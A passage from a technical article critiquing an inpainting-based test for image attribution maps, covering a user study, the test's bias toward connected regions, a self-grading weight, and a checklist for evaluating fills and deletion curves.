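In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses about images for which the old and new tests ranked different maps higher. They saw both maps and chose the one that better fitted the picture and the prediction. A large majority chose the map that the inpainting test ranked higher, and they agreed closely with one another. This is evidence only of plausibility, because the participants couldn't see what the network used, though Cohen and colleagues take it as a sign of faithfulness too. People may also simply prefer a smooth patch covering the object to the scattered dots that SmoothGrad often produces.

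### Whether the inpainting test favours smooth maps

The prompt can also favour smooth maps. Stable Diffusion needs a connected area to paint a convincing wolf, and Grad-CAM's maps usually provide one, unlike maps made of scattered patches. If a map wrongly marks a large stretch of lawn beside the dog, the inpainter could paint a whole wolf there and change the prediction. The map would then score well even though the lawn had not affected the original prediction. The 50% limit on the inpainted area doesn't prevent this, because a wolf can fit into much less than half a picture.

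This also makes random patches a weak baseline, since they are scattered. A fairer control would be a connected region of the same size at a random position, or an attribution map from a different photograph.

When the prediction does change to the target class, the test multiplies the credit by a weight. Let A be the patches that the attribution method ranks highest for "wolf" in the inpainted picture, B the patches it ranks highest for "wolf" in the original, and M the inpainted patches. The weight is

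w = |A ∩ (B ∪ M)| / |A|,

the share of A that lies in B or M. Its purpose is to confirm that the inpainted patches caused the change. But the method under test produces both A and B, so it helps to grade itself.

The weight is higher for maps that stay the same from one picture to the next, whether or not they are right. A useless method that marks the centre of every picture makes A, B and M identical, so its weight is always 1. For random maps that each cover a share p of the picture, the weight averages 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.19 when p is 10% and 0.75 when p is 50%. If both methods changed 60% of the predictions at 10%, the fixed map would score 0.60 and the random one about 0.11.

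Consistent with this concern, an ablation by Cohen and colleagues found that the attribution methods' grades were closer together without the weight, so some of the clear separation comes from the weight and not from changed predictions. Painting in the tenth-ranked class instead of the second made the results slightly less stable but kept the best methods on top, which is some reassurance about the choice of class. Changing the class doesn't test the preference for connected regions, because every prompt needs room for an object. Anyone using this test should report the results with and without the weight and include a fixed central patch among the methods.

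### A checklist

The order of these checks matters, because a deletion curve means little if the fill has failed one of the earlier tests.

| | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the main fill, the regions, the class and the score before comparing any maps | The conclusion holds only for a set-up chosen after seeing the results |
| 2 | Cover random and probably irrelevant regions of the same size and shape | The score falls about as much as it does for the top-ranked regions |
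| 3 | Count the classes that replace the original prediction | The same unrelated class appears for many different pictures |
| 4 | Cover an object that is known to matter, such as one pasted into the picture | The score hardly changes, so the content survives or the fill restores it |
| 5 | Look at a sample of the filled pictures | An outline, a shadow or a new object is visible in the gap |
| 6 | Make the map again with an unrelated fill | The top-ranked regions change |
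| 7 | Cover regions with low scores together as well as separately | The score falls only when several are missing, so they contain the same evidence |
| 8 | Plot both removal orders, using one fill, beside a random order and a fixed central patch | The curves overlap, or the random order or the central patch does better than the map |
| 9 | Grade the map with a fill that played no part in making it | The map's advantage disappears |
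| 10 | If the test involves retraining, train another network on the masks alone | The masks are enough to predict the class |
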